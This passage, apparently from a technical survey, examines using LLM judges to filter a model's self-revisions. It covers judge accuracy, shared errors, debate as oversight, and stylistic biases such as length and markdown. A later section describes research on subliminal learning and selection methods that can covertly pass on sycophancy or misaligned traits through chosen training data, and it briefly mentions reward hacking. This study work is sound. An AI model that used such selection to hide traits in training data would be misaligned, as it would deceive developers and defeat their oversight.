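Part of the drop may come from the mix of questions, since 57% of the new pairs tested general knowledge, compared with 44% of the old ones. GPT-4o, though weaker overall, judged Claude's answers better than Claude did, which is the most useful result for filtering. Claude had answered these questions inconsistently, and a filter is only useful on prompts where the generator sometimes fails. An external judge can therefore be somewhat weaker than the generator and still improve on self-judging.

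### Judges that can't answer the question themselves

Models that are better at producing correct answers also tend to be better at judging answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters compare their own answers with those of seven other models. They counted only the pairs in which exactly one answer was right. The correlation between a model's accuracy as a judge and as a generator was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in coding.

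Even the best judges did badly on questions they had got wrong themselves. In mathematics comparisons where Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model in the study, was wrong and the other model was right, it chose its own answer 86% of the time. Roytburg and colleagues' control suggests that much of this was a failure to recognise the right answer rather than a bias towards its own text. An external judge that would get the same question wrong is therefore likely to choose the wrong answer too.

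In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had experts and judge models mark other models' answers to 160 business and finance questions written by professionals, and to difficult questions from an older benchmark. Without a correct answer to consult, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. A judge's average benchmark score therefore matters less than whether it can answer the questions the generator gets wrong.

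### Errors that the judge and the generator share

Suppose the generator answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge answers 80% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge can correctly answer 80% of the questions the generator gets wrong, so it can catch most of the bad revisions. But if the judge can only answer questions that the generator can also answer, it can't answer any of the ones the generator gets wrong, and it could accept nearly all of the bad revisions even though its accuracy is still 80%.

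In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, after adjusting for the overlap that their accuracy alone would produce. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Pombal and colleagues also found that judges from five model families tended to pass the same failures. A judge from a different company may therefore still miss what the generator missed.

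Several judges can catch more errors than one if they don't all miss the same ones. In *Reasoning Jury*, combining judges helped mostly by catching errors that a single judge had missed, which would lower f.

A less obvious problem is that a weak judge also rejects good revisions. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves an extreme case for questions with two possible answers. If a judge marks several models against its own answers, and each model gets everything right that the judge does plus some more, the judge marks the extra correct answers wrong because they differ from its own. It therefore ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of their accuracy.

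Real models don't overlap so neatly. But Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, which scored 79% on MMLU, rank the ten best models on that exam, and its ranking was still badly wrong.

In a filter, the same effect would remove revisions that draw on knowledge the judge lacks. The weaker judge in the first example rejected 40% of the good revisions, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. The rejection rate is probably highest on difficult prompts, which would shift the training data toward material that both models already handle well. A developer can check for this by comparing the judge's acceptance rate on easy and hard prompts whose correct answers are known.

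### A theorem about evaluation

Dorner and colleagues' main result concerns how many expert labels a judge can save a developer who wants to know a model's average score. Experts mark a random sample of the model's answers, and the judge marks many more at almost no cost. The developer can use the sample to see how far off the judge's marks are on average and correct for that.

The benefit of the judge's verdicts depends on ρ, their correlation with the true scores. An unbiased method of this kind can make a set of expert labels worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many. By the theorem, if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model itself succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. With such a judge, 500 expert labels are worth at most 1,000, however many verdicts the developer buys.

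In Dorner and colleagues' main tests, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit also rises as the judge improves, reaching 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model.

The theorem is about estimating an average, so it doesn't directly limit filtering, which improves a collection of revisions as long as t is higher than f. Suppose b = 0.9, t = 0.8 and f = 0.3. The judge agrees with the truth 79% of the time, less often than the generator succeeds, so the theorem applies. Here ρ² is 0.12, so adding the judge to 500 expert labels gives an estimate at most as precise as about 570 expert labels would give alone. Used as a filter, the same judge still cuts the share of bad revisions from 10% to 4%.

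The theorem matters more when the developer wants to check the filter. The weak judge can't verify its own output, so the developer needs labels from people or a better source to estimate t and f. When the generator is strong, many of those labels are uninformative. If 90% of revisions are good, a random sample of 300 contains only about 30 bad ones. An f of 0.3 measured on 30 cases has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

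Agreement with human raters is no substitute for the two rates, t and f. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge whose verdicts carry no information can still have an agreement rate anywhere from 50% to just under 100%. For example, if 90% of revisions are good and a judge accepts 90% at random, its verdicts are correct 82% of the time, and its acceptance rate matches the true share of good revisions. But it accepts good and bad revisions at the same rate (t = f = 0.9), so it is useless as a filter.

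### When checking is easier than writing

Judging an answer can be easier than producing it, though the theorem assumes the two are about equally hard. A person who can't find the factors of a large number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. If a revision has a property that is easy to check, a weak judge may be good enough.

Tan and colleagues had four judges also solve the benchmark's questions. The judges' overall scores for solving and judging were close, but all four were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and worse at judging code than at writing it. GPT-4o solved 59% of the mathematics questions and judged 75% of the mathematics pairs correctly. In coding, it solved 74% of the questions and judged 60% of the pairs correctly. This may be because a wrong step in a calculation is visible on the page, while a bug may show up only when the program runs.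 The benchmark has 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

When the judge is weaker than the generator, the simplest way to check revised code is to run tests on it. A developer can reject a program that fails a test without asking a judge, however capable the generator is. This works for any revision with a property that a program can check, such as a data format, a word limit or a numerical answer. But tests only cover what their writer thought of, so a program can pass them all and still be insecure or hard to maintain.

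A judge can also use tools for part of its work. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) presents ReVeR, which writes its criteria from the task, marks them separately, and can run code to gather evidence. It was more accurate on average than rubric-based reward models that compare pairs, and models trained on its verdicts performed better. The paper also reports that a judge's accuracy at picking the better answer is distinct from its usefulness for training, so a developer should test the trained model as well as the judge.

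A judge that has a correct reference answer can compare the revision with it and doesn't need to know the answer itself. Krumdick and colleagues found that references written by experts largely removed the problem with questions the judge couldn't solve. A small Qwen model given good references agreed with the experts more often than GPT-4o given references written by a model. References suit revisions about mathematics, facts and law, and would let a weak judge catch the wrong notice period in the tenant's answer.

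*Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a model to grade GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. Human raters, who had the official answers and the relevant laws, considered 72% of the answers correct. The grader accepted 85% of those and only about 3% of the rest. Keeping only the answers it accepted would raise the share of correct answers from 72% to 98.6%. Many of the correct answers it rejected were probably not specific enough for the grader.

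Writing references takes expert time, and a developer who has a full expert answer to every prompt could train on those answers directly. References save the most work when they are short, such as a figure or the name of a statute, and the generator supplies the explanation. The developer also needs to check that the judge follows the references, because a judge sometimes ignores one that conflicts with its training.

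Training can make a small model a better judge without making it a better generator. In Tan and colleagues' study, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary model and 64.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison favours the reward model because it scores each answer separately, so it can't lose points for changing its choice when the answers are reordered, and random scores would give it 50%. Other trained judges did badly, and PandaLM scored 13%.

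A trained judge may also become less reliable as generators improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied judges trained on one generation of models' answers. Most had difficulty judging answers from newer, stronger models but did better on answers from older ones. A developer who uses the same judge over several rounds of self-revision therefore needs to recheck t and f in each round.

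### Debate

Debate is meant to help a weak judge by having two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers. The judge then decides which answer is right. In filtering, one copy could argue for keeping the revision and the other for rejecting it. A judge too weak to find a flaw might still recognise it when an opponent points it out.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with having the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for an answer that might be wrong. Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy across the tasks tested when the consultant's side was assigned at random. It also beat judging alone when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. The results were mixed on mathematics, coding and other tasks where the judge had the same information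 as the debaters.

Debate therefore looks most promising for revisions based on a long document, such as a summary of a contract, where each side can quote the clause that supports it. It looks less useful for a proof the judge can't follow, because the judge may not follow the objection either. In a later paper, *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Lang, Huang and Li gave a weak model the arguments of strong debaters as extra context, which made its labels better training data for a strong model. Each debate takes several long responses from a strong model, so it would cost far more than an ordinary verdict.

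### Whether the generator learns the judge's mistakes

A weak judge's mistakes don't necessarily carry over to the trained model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) found that strong models fine-tuned on labels from much weaker ones usually became more accurate than their teachers. When GPT-4 learned from a model at the level of GPT-2 on standard language tasks, it typically closed about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 could achieve with correct labels.

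The likely reason is that the strong model already knows much of what it needs for the task. Training on imperfect labels can bring out that knowledge, and random mistakes in the labels partly cancel out. Consistent mistakes are more harmful because the model can learn them as a rule. A filter that accepts bad revisions at random may therefore do less damage than one that always accepts the same kind of bad revision.

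The results were much weaker on a task closer to judging advice, learning which chatbot replies people prefer. There, the strong model usually closed only about 10% of the gap. Goel and colleagues later found that student models gain more when their knowledge differs from their teachers', so a judge that misses the same errors as the generator works poorly both as a teacher and as a filter.

Other work suggests that losing difficult examples may do limited harm. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models fine-tuned on hard questions. A developer might therefore do better to train only on easy revisions that a weak judge can assess reliably than to include hard ones that it can't.

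None of these experiments filtered self-revisions. A bad revision that passes the filter contains the generator's own mistake, so training on it could strengthen an error the model already tends to make. A wrong label from a weak teacher, by contrast, may contradict what the student has already learned.

### Why tone and harmlessness are harder to check

A mathematical answer is right or wrong, and one invalid step is enough to reject a proof. There is no such test for tone, because careful readers can disagree about whether a reply is warm or patronising. Harmlessness also depends on facts outside the text. The same explanation of a drug's maximum dose can help a nurse and endanger someone in crisis, and refusing to give it to either of them protects the person in crisis but leaves the nurse without help.

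Judges' verdicts are less reliable on the medical conversations in HealthBench than on code. Pombal and colleagues checked five large judges, one from each model family, against the benchmark's own test for judges, and they scored between 0.61 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5, which was almost always right about code, scored 0.64. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but HealthBench describes scores in this range as solid, which suggests that people's own judgments differ considerably.

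A stronger judge may not help much with revisions for tone and harmlessness, since the small judge JEV came much closer to GPT-6 on ordinary chat and safety comparisons than on mathematics or code. Using a weak judge therefore does the least harm on the revisions that are hardest to verify. The larger problem with tone and harmlessness is that b, t and f all depend on whose opinion counts as correct, and neither tests nor reference answers can settle that.

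Many revisions involve both kinds of quality, so the developer can divide up the checks. For the tenant's answer, the developer can check the notice period against a short reference, check the length with a program, and use a small judge to decide whether the answer recommends an advice service. People then only need to label a sample for what remains, such as whether the warning about eviction is clear without being frightening.

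## How a judge's stylistic preferences enter the trained model

An external judge can change a generator's style without writing any of its training data. The size of the change depends on how much more often the judge accepts revisions with a given stylistic feature than revisions without it, and on how many times the developer repeats the filtering.

### How a preference compounds

A filter changes the odds of a stylistic feature in the same way that it changes the odds of a good revision:

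> new odds of the feature = old odds × (acceptance rate with the feature / acceptance rate without it)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 revisions use bullet points, 600 are plain prose, and the two groups are equally good. The judge accepts 70% of the bulleted revisions and 50% of the plain ones, so it keeps 280 and 300. The share with bullet points rises from 40% to 48%, because filtering multiplies the odds of bullet points by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. If the developer trains the generator on the kept revisions and filters its new revisions with the same judge, the odds grow by the same factor again. The share reaches 57% after the second round and 65% after the third.

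A stricter filter may keep fewer bad revisions, but it can also increase the effect of the judge's stylistic preferences. Suppose the judge's scores for bulleted and plain revisions follow bell curves of the same width, with bulleted revisions scoring slightly higher on average. At a threshold that half of the plain revisions pass, 70% of the bulleted ones pass. If the developer raises the threshold until only 10% of the plain revisions pass, about 22% of the bulleted ones still do. Bulleted revisions are then 2.2 times as likely to pass as plain ones, up from 1.4 times, and their share of the data rises from 40% to 60% in a single round.

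Length isn't capped at 100%, as a proportion is, but it drifts slowly when filtering is the only cause. Suppose revisions average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and every extra 100 words makes acceptance 1.4 times as likely. The kept revisions then average about 208 words. With a standard deviation of 100, they average about 234. The judge can only select from the revisions the generator produces, so a judge that prefers length raises the average much more when the generator pads some revisions heavily.

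These figures hold only if the trained generator reproduces the kept data exactly, which it rarely does. A short or gentle fine-tuning run may leave it closer to its old style. The method of choosing each word can instead exaggerate the new style. If the software always picks the most likely next word, a model that only slightly favours bullet points on some prompt may use them there nearly every time.

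A judge's preference for bullet points changes the style of the trained model's answer to a given prompt only where the generator sometimes uses bullet points and sometimes doesn't. Suppose the generator always uses them for recipes and never for personal advice. The filter then raises the share of bullet points in the training data only by dropping more of the advice prompts, and the trained model still answers each kind of prompt in its old style. If the judge compares each revision with the first answer, its preference also has no effect when both have bullet points.

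### What judges prefer

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had people and 12 judge models compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for people. Ten of the 12 judges favoured length more than people did.

The effect was larger than the average in pairs of very unequal length. When the lengths differed by less than a quarter, judges and people favoured the longer answer on overall quality about equally, with a gap of −0.2 percentage points. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 points more often than people did. The padded kettle answer is in this second group because it is three times the length of the original. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of padding, since longer answers also tend to have more content. Also, only one person labelled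 each pair.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) isolated the effect of padding better by expanding answers to about 2.8 times their length without improving them. The table gives two differences, both of which would be zero for an unbiased judge: the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, and the share for answers with markdown formatting (headings, bold type and lists) minus the share for plain prose with the same content.

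| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Each length score comes from only 50 pairs, so GPT-4o and Claude may have no real length preference. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. Some of that preference could reflect a real gain in readability, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges and 53% for GPT-4o.

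In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took answers containing one of six features (bold, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links or an affirmative tone), removed only that feature, and had judges compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the feature 76% to 90% of the time, depending on the feature. In existing preference datasets, people also tended to favour bold, lists and an affirmative tone, usually less strongly than GPT-4, but showed no preference for emojis or links.

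A judge's preferences about confidence and tone can do more damage than a preference for bullet points because changing confidence or tone can change what an answer claims. The revised answer to the tenant said that "in many places" a landlord can evict someone for unpaid rent. A judge that favors confident wording might prefer the more forceful but less accurate "You will be evicted". If the filter keeps many such revisions, the generator learns to drop qualifications that a reader needs.

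*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of mistake. The researchers altered human-labelled pairs by adding an irrelevant attribute, such as a confident tone, a cheerful mood or an impressive citation, and used a strong model to discard pairs in which the change had affected which answer was better. One example adds the word "undoubtedly" to the false statement that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. They count a mistake as bias only if the irrelevant attribute causes it, so a judge that gets this example wrong because it can't compare decimals isn't counted as biased. Across 18 judges, they found substantial biases that varied from model to model.

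### Judges that changed a model's style

Zhang and colleagues also tested how these preferences enter trained models. They first trained reward models on about 72,000 preference pairs, excluding any that contained bold type or lists, and then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the feature. Adding about 500 bold pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. The same proportion of list pairs raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. So when a developer trains a small judge on a large judge's verdicts, a fairly rare pattern in those verdicts can become a strong preference in the small judge. However, the added pairs all favoured the feature, and real verdicts would be less consistent.

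The next experiment used the reward models to select among a generator's own answers. Llama 3 8B wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the generator to prefer the highest-ranked answer to the lowest-ranked. As in filtering, the reward model wrote none of the text. All four generators trained this way used bold and lists more often than the original model. The increase in bold was larger when the reward model had been trained with extra bold pairs.

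The generator trained with the cleaned reward model, which was close to neutral on lists, also used more of both features, so the judge's preferences may not explain the whole increase. The better answers may have contained more formatting, or DPO may have amplified a small preference.

Repeated rounds of training increased bias more than extra data did. Zhang and colleagues split 60,000 prompts into three batches and trained the generator on each batch before it wrote answers for the next. After one batch of 20,000, the generator was about as biased as one trained on all 60,000 at once, and the later batches made it more biased. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, also produced more bias than a single round of DPO. A developer who filters once should therefore expect less bias than one who repeats the cycle.

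Ordinary filtering probably also amplifies the judge's stylistic preferences less than DPO does. Fine-tuning only on accepted revisions trains the generator to use bullet points about as often as those revisions do, so 48% in the data is a rough target. DPO has no such target, so if the preferred and rejected texts often differ in formatting, it can push the generator's use of bullet points well above their share in the data.

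### Traits that nobody can see in the text

A program can count bullet points, words and exclamation marks. A filter could also pass on a trait that isn't visible in any of the revisions it keeps, which would be more worrying.

The idea comes from *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They instructed a model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any output containing anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a second model on the rest. That model became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data included neither the instruction nor any text about cats. The effect was strongest when both models had the same base model.

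In subliminal learning, the biased model *generates* the training text, so the effect doesn't show that a biased judge can pass on its preferences by selecting text. The effect can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on how many weights LoRA added and on the instructions the model received. In one setting, a trained Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the standing instruction used in training, but in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. They found no effect when they trained all of the model's weights, although training all the weights can also produce the effect with a suitable learning rate and much more data.

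A model can sometimes pick up a preference from text generated by a model from another family. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, three models from different families each came to favour a particular leader, place or religion after training on normal-looking answers written by a biased model. This wasn't strictly subliminal, because the answers contained faint associations with the target of the bias. The preference also sometimes shifted to a different target, as when training on text from a model that favoured Stalin produced one that favoured Lenin.

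### Hidden effects of selection

The clearest evidence about selection comes from Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*. They started with ordinary preference data and a target behaviour written as an instruction, such as "always answer in Spanish". For each pair, they measured how much the instruction increased a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one:

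> score = (log-probability of chosen − log-probability of rejected, with the instruction) − (the same difference without it)

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* trained another model on the highest-scoring pairs, without the instruction. The selected data contained no Spanish, yet the trained model answered in Spanish. Other subsets gave models a favourite animal or the persona of an evil ruler. The paper reports that a selected subset also worked on models with different architectures, so the effect doesn't require the close relationship between models that subliminal learning usually does.

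Syla and Li (2026) explain in lecture notes why a judge's stylistic preferences can enter the trained model. Almost any pair of answers is slightly more or less compatible with a given behaviour, even if the subject of the answers is unrelated to it. In a random sample, these small tendencies largely cancel out. In a sample chosen because they all point the same way, they add up and training moves the model in that direction, even though no single example would look suspicious to a reader.

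*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used the same method to pass on sycophancy or misaligned behaviour by selecting 25,000 pairs from 740,000. Most filters are far less selective. This one kept 3.4% of the data, chosen for one purpose, while the judge in the bullet-point example keeps 58%, chosen mainly for quality. These results show that a malicious developer or judge could hide a trait in selected data, but not that an honest judge does so by accident.

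*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a judge with an incidental preference. An unbiased Qwen 2.5 7B model wrote five continuations of each number list, and a second copy, instructed to love a certain animal, acted as the judge. The researchers scored each continuation by how much more likely the instruction made it, then used the scores to train the first copy. Fine-tuning on the top-scoring continuations, the nearest equivalent of filtering, raised its preference for cats by 0.9 points, for lions by 2.0 and for pandas by 1.0, relative to a control. DPO raised it by 5.5 points for cats and 9.5 for lions, but only 0.3 for pandas.

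Those results depended on reading the judge's internal probabilities, whereas an ordinary filter uses its verdict. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge choose between two number lists, the method mostly stopped working. Models trained on the lists it chose usually showed a weaker preference for the animal than models trained on the lists it rejected. A judge already trained to have the preference did better for lions and pandas but failed for cats. The judge and the trained model shared a base model, but a developer would usually choose an external judge from another family. These results suggest that an ordinary external filter carries little risk of this kind, although larger models might behave differently.

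Hidden effects can also come from who wrote the accepted text. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the open model OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the training data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour.

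Half of the data paired answers from a large Qwen model, which often gave in, with answers from a tiny one, which rarely did. Training on those pairs alone brought the rate of giving in to 35%, and reversing their labels brought it down to 0.6%. In most of the other half, GPT-4.1 had judged answers from 23 models. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the increase from training on all the data. Blank and colleagues suggest that larger models both write better answers and give in more often, so a judge that selects for quality tends to select their answers. A self-revision filter largely avoids this problem because the same model wrote every answer the judge evaluates.

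Blank and colleagues also show that the effect of hidden selection depends on the data and the training method. The selection technique of Aden-Ali and colleagues worked on an older preference dataset, but on OLMo's Qwen pairs it raised the rate by less than three points over a random subset. Plain fine-tuning on the chosen answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on plain fine-tuning data because its examples are less varied than preference pairs.

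Reading the data is a poor safeguard, since removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples did not make OLMo less sycophantic. A better test is to train a second copy of the generator on a random subset of the revisions, equal in size to the filtered set, and compare how the two models behave. This requires another training run, but any difference beyond chance comes from the judge's choices.

### Controlling length and format

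The developer can measure the judge's preferences for visible features before training. A program counts how many accepted and rejected revisions contain a feature, and the acceptance rates with and without it give the ratio in the formula. In the bullet-point example, a sample of 1,000 revisions would measure the gap of 20 percentage points to within about six points.

A gap could also mean that bulleted revisions are better. To find out, the developer can remove the formatting from a few hundred revisions and have the judge compare each one with the formatted version, as Zhang and colleagues did. If the judge prefers the formatted version much more often than people do, the developer has reason to correct for the judge's preference.

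In 2024, Dubois and colleagues proposed *length-controlled win rates*, which estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. This corrects a model's average score, but filtering requires a decision on each revision. The developer can instead estimate how much the judge's score tends to rise with length and subtract that amount from each revision's score.

This correction can go too far. All five of Soumik's judges correctly preferred a complete answer to a shortened one at least 88% of the time. People in the PRIMEAPE study also chose the longer answer more than half the time. The developer should therefore remove only the part of the judge's length preference that exceeds people's own, and measuring that part requires some human labels.

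A simpler method is to set the same acceptance rate for each style. In the example, the developer would keep the top-scoring 58% of each group, which is 232 bulleted revisions and 348 plain ones. The total is still 580, and bulleted revisions still make up 40% of it. The method needs scores instead of pass-or-fail verdicts, and it treats the two groups as equally good even when one is better.

Matching the two texts in length and format gives the judge less opportunity to choose on style. In PRIMEAPE, the gap between judges and people on overall quality nearly disappeared when the texts were close in length. To prevent the judge from directly favouring formatting, the software can remove bold type and bullet points from both texts before the judge reads them, then store the original version of the winner. However, this stripping can damage tables and code.

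Matching length is harder because good revisions often need to be longer. The first answer to the tenant had eight words and the revision had 41. A rule that limited revisions to the length of the first answer would have excluded the warning about eviction. The generator could instead write two revisions of similar length for the judge to choose between, with a separate check that the winner improves on the first answer.

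Judges seem to favour long answers less when they are given narrow criteria that leave out style. In PRIMEAPE, judges favoured longer answers 6.5 points more than people did when judging how natural an answer was, but only 1.4 points more when judging its relevance. Zhang and colleagues compared two datasets that GPT-4 had labelled. The preferred answers averaged 36% longer than the others in the dataset where GPT-4 gave an overall preference, and 13% longer in the one where it first scored qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The datasets also contained different answers, so the scoring method may not account for the whole difference.

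A judge can still let style affect its view of accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately, was almost neutral on lists and emojis but chose bold text 98% of the time. Soumik found that combining a rubric with step-by-step reasoning and judging the answers in both orders raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those gains are for verdicts in general, so they don't show that the preference for markdown fell. After changing the rubric, the developer needs to repeat the test with and without formatting.

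A developer who trains a reward model as the judge can reduce its preference for formatting by giving it two outputs, one for quality and one that absorbs the effect of formatting. Training discourages the quality output from varying with the amount of bold or the number of lists, and the developer then filters on that output alone. When Zhang and colleagues applied this method to both features, the model's preference for bold fell from 89% to 50.5% and its preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 53%, while its accuracy on a standard test of reward models stayed about the same.

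They also tried deleting every training pair that contained the features. This removed the preferences too, but it discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhou and colleagues instead add an attractive but irrelevant attribute to worse answers and train the judge on them, so that it learns to ignore the attribute. They report less bias with little loss of general accuracy. These methods require access to the judge's weights, so they suit a small local judge better than a hosted frontier model.

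### Panels of judges

Another option is to have several judges from different model families vote, which works when their stylistic preferences differ. Suppose five judges each accept half of the plain revisions, vote independently, and keep a revision by majority. If one judge accepts 70% of bulleted revisions and the other four accept half, the panel accepts 57.5% of them. Bulleted revisions are then 1.15 times as likely to be kept as plain ones, compared with 1.4 times if that one judge filtered alone. If another judge accepts only 30% of bulleted revisions, the two preferences cancel out and the panel keeps bulleted and plain revisions at the same rate.

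A majority vote among five judges makes the problem worse if all five prefer bullet points. If each judge independently accepts 70% of bulleted revisions and 50% of plain ones, the panel accepts 84% of the bulleted revisions and still 50% of the plain ones. The ratio of the two acceptance rates therefore rises from 1.4 to about 1.67. After three rounds, bulleted revisions make up 76% of the data, compared with 65% under a single judge. Voting reduces random variation, but it doesn't reduce a preference that the judges share. Real judges don't vote independently, so the increase would be smaller in practice. If they always agreed, the panel would behave like a single judge.

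Zhang and colleagues' results show which preferences a panel of judges might cancel out. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the version with the feature won, for GPT-4 Turbo and six open models.

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | Range across the other six | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 89.5% | 37.5–99.3% | 85% |
| Lists | 75.8% | 50.0–93.5% | 73% |
| Links | 87.3% | 27.0–84.8% | 66% |
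| Exclamation marks | 80.5% | 28.5–77.8% | 57% |
| Emojis | 86.8% | 15.0–97.3% | 54% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% | 21.0–85.0% | 52% |

Some judges strongly favoured emojis and an affirmative tone while others strongly disfavoured them, so these preferences nearly cancel out when averaged. Six of the seven judges favoured bold text, so a panel of them would too. Several of the open models were built on Llama 3, which may have made their preferences more alike, but Soumik found a strong preference for markdown in judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta. Choosing judges from different companies therefore offers little protection against formatting bias.

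Mikhailov and colleagues also found that their judges shared tastes. When choosing which answer sounded more natural, the five best judges agreed with one another at 0.47 and with people at 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Judges from the same family agreed on average about as much as judges from different families (0.30 and 0.29). In 8.9% of cases, all five judges agreed on a verdict that contradicted the human label, and in most of those cases the human label was a tie. A judge choosing between two equally good answers can only go by taste, and these judges often had the same taste.

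The judges' majority vote scored 48.9 on a combined measure of accuracy, below the 49.4 of the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Before paying for a panel, the developer can test each candidate judge on the same texts with and without a stylistic feature such as bold type. The test helps identify judges with opposing preferences, two of which are more useful than five that all favor the same feature.

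### The generator's own style

Self-judging doesn't avoid these problems, because the generator also prefers some styles to others. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a text's style as one influence on self-preference. If the generator prefers the style it already uses most, self-judging makes that style more common still. In the earlier example, plain prose was in the majority and the two styles did not differ in quality. A self-judging generator that accepted plain revisions 1.4 times as often as bulleted ones would reduce bullet points from 40% to about 20% after three rounds, while the external judge raised them to 65%.

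One effect of this reinforcement would be less variety. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers written by the same model, by a mixture of four models, or by people. They then used the original model to measure the perplexity of the fine-tuned model's answers, meaning how hard they were to predict, where 1 is completely predictable. Perplexity averaged 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on the model's own answers, 1.38 after the mixture and 2.68 after the human answers.

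These differences come from who generated the data, which nobody filtered by style. In a self-revision pipeline, the generator writes all of the text whichever judge is used, so an external judge does not add the variety that came from mixing sources. It can only keep unusual revisions that the generator would have rejected. It is also uncertain whether self-judging narrows the data further, because Pombal and colleagues found that a preference for predictable text did not explain self-preference in their tests.

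A developer who switches to self-judging to avoid an external judge's bias towards padding may get the same padding from the generator. The average answer more than doubled in length over Yuan and colleagues' rounds of self-judging, so their model evidently gave higher scores to answers longer than it usually wrote.

Developers can choose between the two judges more easily by measuring their preferences than by reasoning from principle. They can have both judges assess the same thousand revisions, then compare the length, formatting and confidence of the revisions each judge keeps with those of a sample that people have approved. A program should measure these traits, because an external judge that also grades the trained model may reward the style it selected, which is one form of preference leakage.

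## Why the filtering judge should not also grade the trained model

The filtering judge will tend to overrate the trained generator, because training has moved the generator towards whatever that judge accepts, including what it accepts by mistake and the style it favours. A developer who reuses the judge to check whether the generator has improved avoids writing a new prompt and criteria, but is likely to overestimate the improvement.

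Suppose a developer gives 1,000 new prompts to the generator before and after training, and has a judge pick the better answer to each. The trained model's answer is better on 220 prompts, worse on 180 and equally good on 600. It also uses more bullet points, which the filtering judge favors. That judge gets the 400 clear cases right but picks the trained model in 65% of the ties, which adds 390 wins and brings the win rate to 61%. An unrelated judge with no preference for bullet points splits the ties evenly, which gives a win rate of 52%. The filtering judge therefore overstates the trained model's gain over an even split, putting it at 11 points instead of 2.

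*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this with a simple sum:

> judge's score = true quality + judge's bias + random error

Using more test prompts averages out the random error in the judge's scores but not its bias. Training can improve the model's responses, increase the judge's bias toward them, or both, and you can't tell which from the judge's score alone. The judge's factual mistakes cause the same problem. If it accepted revisions that gave a tenant the wrong notice period, the generator may have learned the error, and the judge will probably miss it again when grading.

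### Preference leakage

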